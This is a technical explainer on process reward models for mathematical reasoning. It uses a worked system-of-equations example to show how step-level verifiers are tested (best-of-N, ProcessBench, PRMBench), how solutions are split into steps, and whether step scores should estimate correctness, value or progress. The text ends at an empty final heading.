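# Process reward models: how step-level verifiers are built and trained

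## What a process reward model does and how it is tested

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a written solution, and scores each step of the solution. Most PRMs are language models, the same kind of system that writes the solutions, with extra training to check them. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, and its training data record only whether the final answer was right. Developers want such checkers because language models still make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. Most of the research is on mathematics because a computer can compare a final answer with an answer key, though there is no such key for the reasoning that leads to it.

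### A worked example and the basic terms

Take the problem of solving 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The right answer is x = 1, y = 7. Suppose a language model writes this:

- Step 1: Double the first equation to get 8x + 6y = 50.
- Step 2: Subtract the second equation to get x = −1.
- Step 3: Put x = −1 into the first equation to get y = 29/3.

Step 2 contains a sign error, because 50 − 49 is 1. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct but uses a wrong number. The pair (−1, 29/3) satisfies the first equation, so checking that equation alone would not reveal the error.

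Now suppose that in a second version the model carries on:

- Step 4: Check the second equation. The left side comes to 51 instead of 49, so go back to the subtraction and correct x to 1.
- Step 5: Put x = 1 into the first equation to get y = 7.

The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action. Here each action is a step, a segment of the solution that receives its own score. A prefix is the problem plus all steps up to a given point. A completion is the text the policy writes from a prefix through to a final answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to many different completions.

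Because of that randomness, a prefix also has a value, which is the probability that a given policy reaches the right answer from it. One could estimate the value after step 2 by having the policy finish the solution eight times. If three completions end at x = 1, y = 7, the estimate is 3/8. The same prefix could have a different value under a different policy, because a policy that habitually checks its work will recover from the mistake more often than one that never does.

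*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes the two reward models by what they output. Given a problem q and a solution x with steps x₁, x₂, …, an ORM outputs a single probability, p = ORM(q, x), that the final answer is correct. A PRM outputs a probability for every step, pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), that step t is correct given the problem and the earlier steps. On the first version of the example, a good ORM would output one low number, while a good PRM would give step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one, so the reader would also know which step to check.

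### Origins

Researchers have trained separate models to check solutions since at least 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers on it. For each test problem, they sampled many candidate solutions and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. Those verifiers would now be called ORMs.

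Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then compared the two kinds of supervision on the same dataset. Their ORM and PRM were both language models that predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, but they were trained on different labels. The ORM's label for every step was whether the final answer was correct, so its score after a step estimates the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. For the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. All steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

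Step labels helped little on GSM8K's short, easy problems. When each model chose among 96 samples from the same fine-tuned policy, 14.8% of the ORM's final answers were wrong, against 14.1% of the PRM's. Among the chosen solutions with the right answer, 4.4% of the ORM's contained a bad step, against 3.5% of the PRM's, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. They cautioned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

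*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) found a clearer gap on MATH, a set of harder problems from competitions. The researchers started from a stronger base model (GPT-4) and collected far more human labels, which they released as the PRM800K dataset. With 1,860 sampled solutions for each of 500 held-out problems, the PRM's top pick was right on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the most common answer on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples.

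Those figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models had different training sets. The ORM's was about ten times larger, and the PRM's was heavily weighted towards wrong solutions that looked convincing. To address this, Lightman and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which they trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers to supply the labels. Step-level supervision still performed clearly better.

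### Uses

The simplest use is choosing. The policy writes several complete solutions and the PRM's scores decide which one to keep.

A PRM can also guide a solution while it is being written. In guided search, the policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores the resulting prefixes, and the policy extends only the best. In the example, some candidates for step 2 would say x = 1 and others x = −1, and a good PRM would score the x = −1 candidates low enough to be discarded before step 3 was written. An ORM with no useful scores for partial solutions cannot do this. Selecting at every step does not always help, though. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that reranking after every step gave 1–2% more final-answer errors than reranking whole solutions.

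The other main use of a PRM is as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which steps deserved it. Step scores can provide that information. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the solution was complete. They then trained the policy to imitate these solutions. The final-answer error rate fell to 12.9%, no better than the 12.7% they got with an ORM in the same role. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes many later papers that use step scores directly in reinforcement learning, as well as applications beyond mathematics, including code, web agents and robotics.

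### Best-of-N

Each of these uses suggests a way to test a PRM. The oldest test, best-of-N, is based on the first use. A fixed policy writes N solutions to each problem, and the PRM scores them all. A program then takes the solution with the highest overall score and checks only its final answer. The result is the percentage of problems for which that answer is correct. If the two versions of the worked example are the candidates (N = 2), a PRM passes if it gives the second version the higher overall score.

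A best-of-N score is hard to interpret without two reference points. One is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no verifier. The other is the ceiling, which is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the N, since a verifier can only choose from those solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report both in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2% and the ceiling was 74.7%, so a verifier could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points. Their own 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% and their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3%. Every other PRM they tested did worse than majority voting.

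The range of possible scores depends on the policy and on N, so best-of-N results from different papers can rarely be compared directly. The test also checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is faulty.

### ProcessBench

A more direct test is to ask the model where the error is. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with 3,400 solutions written by twelve open-source language models. The problems come from four existing datasets of rising difficulty: GSM8K, which accounts for 400 solutions, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which account for 1,000 each. For each solution, the model under test must output the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. For the first version of the worked example, the correct output is 1, meaning the second step.

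The task stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps that build on it count as correct. Once the solution has x = −1, the algebra in step 3 is valid but uses a wrong number.

Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training labeled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more labeled it until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues dropped solutions that never reached three matching answers, discarding about 30% overall. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the benchmark probably lacks some of the most contentious cases.

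A PRM's scores have to be converted into the position of the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and passes the solution if there is none. Scores of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.06 on the worked example would correctly place the error at the second step. For PRMs whose scores are on a scale where 0.5 has no special meaning, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tunes it on the MATH part. Choosing the cut-off on part of the test data slightly inflates the model's results and makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

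The headline number is an F1 score. Let a be the accuracy on solutions that contain an error, where only the exact position of the first error counts as a hit. Let b be the accuracy on solutions without an error. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

which is the harmonic mean of the two. On the GSM8K part, Zhang and colleagues report a = 72.0% and b = 96.4% for their 7-billion-parameter PRM. That gives 2 × 72.0 × 96.4 / (72.0 + 96.4) = 82.4.

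An ordinary average would have given 84.2, so the choice of mean hardly matters here. It matters a great deal when a model scores high on one measure and low on the other. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset with automatically produced labels. On Omni-MATH, that PRM passed 95.0% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. The ordinary average is 49.5, while the F1 score is 7.7, which better reflects that the PRM approves nearly everything.

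Best-of-N and ProcessBench can classify the same text differently. The second version of the worked example ends in the right answer, so best-of-N counts it as a success, but under a literal reading of the ProcessBench task, its earliest error is still at position 1, even if a later step repairs it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats picking right answers and detecting wrong steps as different properties and calls for reporting both.

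ProcessBench has also become easier for the strongest models. *OPV* (2025) reports F1 scores above 90% for most long-reasoning models on the looser question of whether a solution contains any error. It attributes this to the benchmark's solutions, which come from older models that did not reason at length before answering and made more elementary mistakes. *GPRM* (November 2026) still uses ProcessBench to compare its model with others.

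### PRMBench

ProcessBench does not classify errors by type. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to introduce specific faults. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Unlike ProcessBench, it includes labels beyond the first error, and a test case contains 2.1 faulty steps on average.

The cases fall into nine types under three headings. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied in the wrong domain, and wrong claims made confidently. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, plus a control in which a correct but different solution should pass. PRMScore, on which random guessing gets 50, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores over individual steps, one for finding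 faulty steps and one for recognising good ones.

At publication, people scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. The breakdown is more informative than the total. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest trained PRM in the comparison, scored 73.9 on soundness but only 54.6 on simplicity, barely above chance. Its training partly explains the low simplicity score, since a PRM trained to detect wrong steps would not be expected to flag steps that are merely redundant. GPT-4o wrote the planted errors on request, so they may not resemble the ones policies make unprompted. Song and colleagues had volunteers check a tenth of the cases, and the volunteers judged over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable. This supports the labels but does not show that the errors are typical.

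### Four design choices

Anyone who builds a PRM has to decide where each step ends. The worked example has one step per line, but a model's raw output may run several deductions together or spread one over many lines. They also have to decide what the score should estimate. After x = −1, a score for correctness should be near zero, while a score for value could be fairly high if the policy tends to correct its own mistakes. Another choice is whether the PRM outputs its scores directly or writes a critique of the steps before giving a verdict. Best-of-N also requires a way to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, such as multiplying them, taking the lowest or using only the last. These choices interact. In the second version of the example, a PRM that scores each step's own correctness could give 0.1 to step 2 and high scores to the other four. Taking the lowest score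 would then give the whole solution 0.1, even though its final answer is right.

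## Dividing a solution into steps

The boundaries between steps determine which part of a solution each PRM score covers. In the worked example, the sign error is on its own line. If steps 2 and 3 were a single step, a low score would cover both a wrong subtraction and a correct substitution, without showing which one was wrong. If step 2 stopped after "to get", it would contain no claim that could be right or wrong.

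The boundaries also affect how much computation it takes to label training data. Many developers label a step by sampling completions from the end of it and checking how many reach the right answer (a Monte Carlo label). In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 completions per step. Splitting their smaller policy's solutions at blank lines gave an average of 9.6 steps, or about 154 completions per solution. A coarser division averaging 6.0 steps needs 96. Even with the coarser steps, labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs for their larger policy, which has only 7 billion parameters.

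### Line breaks and blank lines

Researchers can train the policy to write clearly separated steps. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to put each step on its own line so that a program could split the solutions reliably. However, other policies may not follow the same format.

Most developers split the policy's output at blank lines. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, lists the ways researchers define a step and finds that splitting by paragraph seems to be the most common. Many language models put line breaks between thoughts unprompted, so the rule works on their output without extra training. Developers can also prompt a model to write a special marker between steps, but *TRACES* describes this as unreliable and inefficient.

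Blank lines reflect a solution's layout, which doesn't always match its logic. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a small Qwen model put blank lines around its equations, so one step contained only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" and the equation became the next step. A PRM has to score the first step before the equation appears, and it will penalise valid reasoning if it treats an unfinished inference as a faulty one. Xiong and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but they instructed their own judge model to accept steps that contain no calculation.

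Splitting at blank lines can also produce too few steps. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026), a preregistered reproduction that involved no PRM, tested whether an answer is more likely to be right when the model's uncertainty about it falls steadily over the solution. To track that uncertainty, Cochran split solutions from four models at blank lines and excluded every problem that yielded fewer than two usable steps. The exclusion rate ranged from 0.0% for a DeepSeek reasoning model to 14.0% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K (185 of 1,319 problems).

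This happened because the prompt asked for each reasoning step on its own line, and Mistral often left no blank lines between steps, so the program read the whole solution as one step. In a sample of solutions, Cochran found that Mistral's had a median of 2 units when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line break. For Qwen2.5-7B, which lost at most 1.7% of its problems, the medians were 7 and 25. A PRM that relied on blank lines would give a one-unit solution a single score, as an ORM does, and its developers might not notice.

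### Cutting where the policy is uncertain

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every candidate. Some researchers use these probabilities to divide a solution into steps. They start a new step where no candidate is much more likely than the rest, on the theory that the solution branches at these points.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measure the uncertainty at position t by its entropy,

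Hₜ = −Σᵥ Pᵥ log Pᵥ,

where Pᵥ is the probability of candidate token v. (They also add a tiny constant inside the logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero.) Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. They cut wherever Hₜ exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1.0.

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the probability that the policy assigned to the token it wrote, and calls this the model's confidence. A step ends at each token whose confidence is below a cut-off, set so that 2% of all tokens fall below it.

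The table applies both measures to three tokens from the sentence "Subtract the second equation to get x = −1", with invented probabilities.

| Token written | Candidates and probabilities | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | Subtract 0.4, Now 0.3, Then 0.2, So 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| second | second 0.97, first 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| − | 1 0.6, − 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1.0, the entropy rule starts a new step at "Subtract" but not at the other two tokens, so it misses the minus sign, where the error occurs. It would miss it however the probability were divided between "1" and "−", because the entropy of a choice between two candidates is at most log 2, about 0.69. A confidence cut-off of 0.5 would pick out both "Subtract" and the minus sign. One step would then end at "x = −", which looks odd but puts a score immediately after the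 error.

In real solutions, the two rules also tend to cut in different places. Cao and colleagues found that the most frequent words at their cuts were function words and connectives such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so". In solutions from a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that formulas made up under 4% of the tokens but 21% of the cuts. Only 2.7% of the cuts fell on line breaks, where most PRMs attach their scores. The choice of 2% is weakly supported. Liu and colleagues based it on a claim they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking.

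Extra rules can prevent cuts in the middle of a formula. *Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps only those that signal a logical transition, such as "thus" or "however". It also requires a minimum distance between cuts and aligns each cut with a sentence boundary. The resulting steps are easier to read, but this method would never place a score right after a minus sign in a formula. Luo and colleagues use the method to assign credit in reinforcement learning and do not train a PRM.

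### How EDU-PRM uses the cuts

To train EDU-PRM (for "entropy-driven uncertainty"), Cao and colleagues use high-entropy positions to generate the training data as well as to divide it into steps. When the policy reaches such a position, the procedure splits the solution into two branches, one for each of the two most probable tokens. Each branch then continues with the most probable token at each position until it reaches another high-entropy position and splits again. The procedure ignores high entropy at opening brackets and similar symbols, because splitting there would create meaningless branches.

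Each branch of the resulting binary tree ends in a final answer. Each fragment between two cuts gets its label from the final answers of the solutions that pass through it, so no person or model has to judge individual steps. Cao and colleagues applied this method to 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, with up to 100 solutions per problem, and obtained about 1.42 million training examples.

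They report results comparable to those of Zhang and colleagues' model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with only 1.5% as much process-level training data. The 1.5% seems to refer to the number of problems, since Zhang and colleagues started from roughly 500,000. The smaller training set still has 1.42 million labelled examples, which is not a small number.

The test was also easier than the standard ProcessBench task. The PRMs only had to judge whether a whole solution was correct, without locating the first error, and the comparison left out Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four 72-billion-parameter PRMs.

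| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 96.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| EDU-PRM | 94.2 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
| EDU-PRM with random sampling between cuts | 71.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Math-Shepherd method, retrained on the same problems | 74.5 | 77.8 | 71.0 |

EDU-PRM matched the Qwen model at this size and scored slightly higher in best-of-128 on MATH (65.5% against 63.6%). The method failed at 7 billion parameters, where its accuracy was 52–56% on test sets in which about half the solutions are correct. The Qwen PRM of that size scored 74–89%.

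The third row of the table shows that the entropy cuts alone were not enough for the success at 72 billion parameters, which also depended on how the policy generated the text between cuts. The version in that row placed its cuts by the same rule, but the policy sampled tokens at random between them instead of always taking the most probable one. It did worse than Math-Shepherd, which doesn't use entropy. Cao and colleagues suggest that random sampling added noise to the training data.

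### Teaching the policy to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues also trained the policy to divide its solutions into steps, but they defined steps by their content. They wrote three rules for these steps, which they call chunks. Each chunk should serve a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation. It should follow a continuous train of thought. A new chunk should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

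To create training examples, Xiong and colleagues sampled solutions to 20,000 problems from the policy and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then made eight attempts to divide each solution according to the rules, and they kept only the attempts that reproduced the original text exactly. They fine-tuned the policy on these examples to mark chunk boundaries as it wrote.

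The fine-tuning did not reduce the policy's accuracy on math problems. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy went from 44.2% to 44.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter policy stayed at 73.3%. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller policy and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one. Reasoning models might benefit more, because splitting at blank lines divides the output of most open reasoning models into over 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test this.

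Like Lightman and colleagues' format, the method requires access to the policy's weights. It can't divide solutions that another model has already written, although one could prompt a large model to segment them by the same rules.

### Scoring every token

The finest possible division treats each token as a step. Monte Carlo labeling then takes too much compute to be practical. The smaller policy in Xiong and colleagues' experiments wrote about 687 tokens per solution, so 16 completions per token would come to roughly 11,000 completions for a single solution. Scoring every token takes little compute, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers already did it in 2021, but they were trained with the correctness of the final answer as the label for every token. A single token is also hard to call correct or incorrect, because a claim usually takes several tokens to state.

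One compromise is to score individual tokens only where the policy is uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested this to guide the policy while it writes. When the probability of the leading candidate token dropped below a threshold, their PRM scored the most probable candidates and a program picked the best. On GSM8K, this raised a Mistral policy's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd lowered it to 75.7% in the same role. On the 500-problem MATH subset, their PRM raised accuracy from 25.0% to 28.6%, and the Math-Shepherd PRM raised it to 27.6%. A PRM may need training on mid-sentence positions to be reliable there, but the two PRMs also differed in their base models and training data, so the comparison does not prove it.

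### Evidence on granularity

A controlled experiment would divide one set of solutions in several ways and train the same PRM on each version with the same labelling budget. Such experiments appear to be rare, and none of the studies above meets all the conditions.

Xiong and colleagues compared steps split at blank lines with chunks, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and two rules for turning completions into labels. For PRMs that output a verdict directly, the division made almost no difference. The average ProcessBench F1 was 27.5 with blank lines and 27.2 with chunks under one rule, and 23.9 and 24.1 under the other. For judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict and are trained with reinforcement learning, chunks raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 and from 31.0 to 36.2. The number of labels cannot explain this gain, because the chunked data had fewer steps (3.5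 million against 5.5 million). But the two sets of solutions probably differed, since the chunks came from the fine-tuned policy.

Liu and colleagues kept the trained PRMs fixed and changed only the positions where they read the scores. In best-of-64 on GSM8K, using five random positions instead of low-confidence tokens changed the result for one of their PRMs from 90.5% to 90.2% and for the other from 85.8% to 87.0%. Using random positions instead of line breaks lowered the results for two older PRMs by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. Best-of-N may be insensitive to the exact positions, since a PRM that detects an error can still give a low score at a later position.

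The choice seems to matter more when the scores are a training signal. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning without a PRM, rewarding each segment by how much it raised the policy's own probability of the correct answer. Dividing solutions by entropy led to faster learning and higher accuracy than dividing them into six segments of equal length. Segments with about two high-entropy tokens gave more precise feedback than those with four, but the extra computation slowed training so much that they did worse in the same amount of time.

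Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, report by far the largest effect of where solutions are cut. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a reward that combined the correctness of the final answer with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In each run they divided solutions into about six segments. Accuracy on MATH was 64.4% when they cut at the highest-entropy tokens, 29.8% with equal segments and 2.4% with random cuts. Training on the final answer alone gave 61.2%.

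Ding and colleagues suggest that equal and random segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so a single reward for a segment either reinforces the error or discourages the correct part. This is plausible, but six entropy-based segments must often be long enough to mix the two as well. Another possibility is that equal and random cuts often fall in the middle of a formula, where the PRM had little or no training. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The policy had scored 49.8% before this training, so the run with random cuts destroyed most of its ability. This shows that bad cuts can ruin a training run, but the 62-point gap does not measure how much less accurate the PRM's scores were.

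## What a step score should estimate

After dividing a solution into steps, developers must choose what each step's score should estimate. They have trained PRMs to estimate three quantities: the correctness of the step, the value of the prefix that ends with it, and its progress, meaning how much it changes the value.

### Three targets on one example

Write xₜ for step t and sₜ for the prefix that ends with it, so that s₀ is the problem alone. For a policy π, the three targets are

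- correctness: cₜ = 1 if xₜ is valid given sₜ₋₁, and 0 if not
- value: Vπ(sₜ) = the probability that π reaches the right answer from sₜ
- progress: Aπ(sₜ₋₁, xₜ) = Vπ(sₜ) − Vπ(sₜ₋₁)

Reinforcement learning researchers call the progress a step makes its advantage. A step's Q-value here is the value of the prefix after the step.

Suppose a policy solves the pair of equations in the worked example 50% of the time from scratch. Once it has doubled the first equation, it succeeds 75% of the time. After the sign error in step 2, it succeeds only in the 25% of attempts where it corrects the mistake.

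| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25 |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 |

All three targets put step 1 above step 2. Step 3 is less clear. If the solution ends there, its value is 0 and the step's progress is −0.25. The literal definition of correctness gives the step a 1, because the substitution is valid given x = −1, but Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule would give it a 0. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question, as ProcessBench does, by labelling only the position of the first wrong step. It also points out that some papers call models that estimate value PRMs, so two PRMs may have different targets.

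### Where the targets disagree

The next table has three more steps for the same problem, again with invented values.

| Step | Value before | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open by restating the first equation | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open by adding the equations to get 11x + 9y = 74 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Make the sign error, with a policy that always checks its answers | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

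The restatement is true but achieves nothing, and only its progress score is zero. Adding the equations is also valid, but it eliminates neither variable and may lead the policy to a longer solution. The step in the last row contains the same error as before, but a policy that checks its answers nearly always corrects it. The step's value is 0.90, higher than the 0.75 that the correct step 1 received under the weaker policy.

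A step's progress and value both depend on which policy finishes the solution. Its correctness is independent of the policy, although people can still disagree about borderline steps. The dependence on policy matters most in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing and values measured before training gradually go out of date.

### Correctness for auditing reasoning

A step score should estimate correctness if it will be used to judge whether an argument holds up. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had reached the right answer, and they found a faulty step in 5.1% of those on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A model that estimates value perfectly could still give many of those faulty steps high scores, because the policy often reaches the right answer despite them.

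Zhang and colleagues also trained PRMs on labels from three sources. The first set covered 860,000 solutions and counted a step as correct if any of eight completions from it reached the right answer, which is a crude measure of value. For the second, a large language model judged whether each step in the same solutions was correct. The third was PRM800K, which has about 264,000 examples labelled by humans.

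| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders, as we would expect if models learn to predict success from value labels and to find errors from correctness labels. But the best-of-8 scores are within a point of each other, and that difference could be chance. Labels from only eight completions are also noisy, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap on ProcessBench.

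Correctness is an imperfect guide to which steps a policy should take. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, and a correctness score would penalise the wrong ones without crediting them for helping. Correct steps can also be hard to define outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that for agents (models that take actions such as opening web pages), the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

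### Value for choosing prefixes

In guided search, a program has to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) argue in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that it should choose the ones likely to reach a correct answer, rather than the ones with no errors so far.

The difference is clear in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, adding the two ones is correct arithmetic, but the remaining 2, 4 and 6 cannot make 24. Yu and colleagues labelled steps first for correctness alone, then for both correctness and helpfulness towards the answer. The two sets of labels agreed on only 56.9% of steps in Game of 24, compared with 98.6% in GSM8K.

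Their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) needs no step labels. Like Uesato and colleagues' ORM, it trains on the final answer's label (1 or 0) at every step. Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this training outputs value. Suppose four training solutions share a prefix and three of them end correctly. The model can output only one number v for that prefix, and its squared error is

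3(v − 1)² + v²,

which is smallest at v = 3/4, the fraction that succeeded. In real data, most long prefixes occur only once, so the model has to learn from similar prefixes, and the proof does not guarantee that it will do this well.

The OVM's estimates then guide a search with K candidates at each step. The table compares the percentage of problems solved by this search and by reranking K complete solutions, both using a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters.

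| Method | GSM8K, K = 20 | GSM8K, K = 100 | Game of 24, K = 20 | Game of 24, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking with an ORM | 65.5 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 95.3 |
| Reranking with a correctness PRM | 66.4 | 70.8 | 60.3 | 93.3 |
| Search with the OVM | 69.0 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 98.3 |

Majority voting over 100 solutions solved 11.7% of the Game of 24 problems. The comparison slightly favours the OVM, because Yu and colleagues report its result with the number of kept candidates that worked best. It is also better evidence about search than about targets, since the ORM and the OVM both learn from final answers.

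Yu and colleagues tested this more directly by using models with different targets to guide the same search. In Game of 24, the correctness PRM failed to steer the policy towards right answers, while the OVM succeeded. A PRM trained on the labels for "correct and helpful" learned faster, but the OVM eventually caught up. On GSM8K with K = 20, the shares of right answers among the final candidates were 65.8% for the OVM, 65.9% for the correctness PRM and 67.4% for the PRM with the combined labels. Estimating value seems to work better than estimating correctness only when valid steps often fail to lead to a solution, which is rare in grade-school word problems.

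### Progress for exploration

Value mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a search that can keep only two prefixes. The current prefixes have values of 0.60 and 0.30, and the policy proposes three next steps for each.

| Starting prefix | Values after each candidate step | Progress of each step |
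|---|---|---|
| Value 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| Value 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

Choosing by value keeps the candidates at 0.70 and 0.55. The 0.55 candidate contains a step that reduced the chance of success, and keeping it eliminates the other line of reasoning. Choosing by progress keeps the candidates at 0.70 and 0.50, one from each starting prefix.

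This example is weaker than it looks. If the policy simply finished both kept prefixes once, the chance of at least one right answer would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 86.5% with value and 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% with progress. Progress can only pay off if the more varied candidates lead to better steps later in the search. Setlur and colleagues accept that value causes no trouble on some problems, or when the search can keep unlimited prefixes, and they don't discard it. Their combined score, which they call the effective reward, is

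Vπ(sₜ) + α[Vμ(sₜ) − Vμ(sₜ₋₁)].

Here π is the base policy, which is being improved, and μ is the prover, a separate policy used only to measure progress. The constant α sets the weight given to progress. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict progress under the prover. In practice, one model is trained to predict value under π and another to predict value under μ, and progress is computed by subtraction.

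### Why the prover has to be a different policy

Using the base policy π as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning. Training makes a step more likely if it did better than the alternatives from the same prefix. Progress is computed by subtracting the value of that prefix, which lowers every alternative's score equally, so progress under π pushes the policy in the same direction as the final-answer reward.

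A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, so values stay near 0 and progress does too. A very strong prover succeeds from almost every prefix, so values stay near 1 and progress is again near 0. Setlur and colleagues show this with the same two equations as in the worked example. One candidate step correctly sets out to eliminate y, and another wrongly concludes that 10x + 9y = 25. A very strong prover recognises that this equation is false, starts again and gets x = 1, y = 7, so both steps have a progress of 0. A less capable prover builds on the false equation and fails, so the two steps get different scores.

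One can make a stronger prover out of the base policy by letting it try K times and keeping a right answer if there is one. If the base policy succeeds from a prefix with probability v, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − v)ᴷ.

The table applies the formula to two pairs of prefixes. In each pair, one prefix follows a good step and the other follows a bad step. The easy pair has base values of 0.75 and 0.25, and the hard pair has 0.05 and 0.01.

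| K | Gap in value, easy pair | Gap in value, hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.0001 | 0.53 |

Extra attempts make the good step easier to distinguish on the hard pair, but they hide the difference on the easy pair because 32 attempts almost always succeed from either prefix. The best prover therefore depends on how strong the base policy is on the given problems.

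Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one small training update improves the base policy. The bound rises with how widely the prover's progress scores vary across the steps the base policy might take next, and with how well those scores agree with the base policy's own progress scores. A good prover must clearly separate the candidate steps without ranking them in nearly the opposite order to the base policy. Neither condition requires the prover to solve problems better than the base policy, so a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

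The theorem assumes exact values for every possible step. Under that assumption, replacing progress with value leaves the update unchanged because, as before, it shifts every alternative from a prefix equally. The theorem can therefore guide the choice of prover, but only experiments can show whether progress is a better target than value.

### What PAVs achieved

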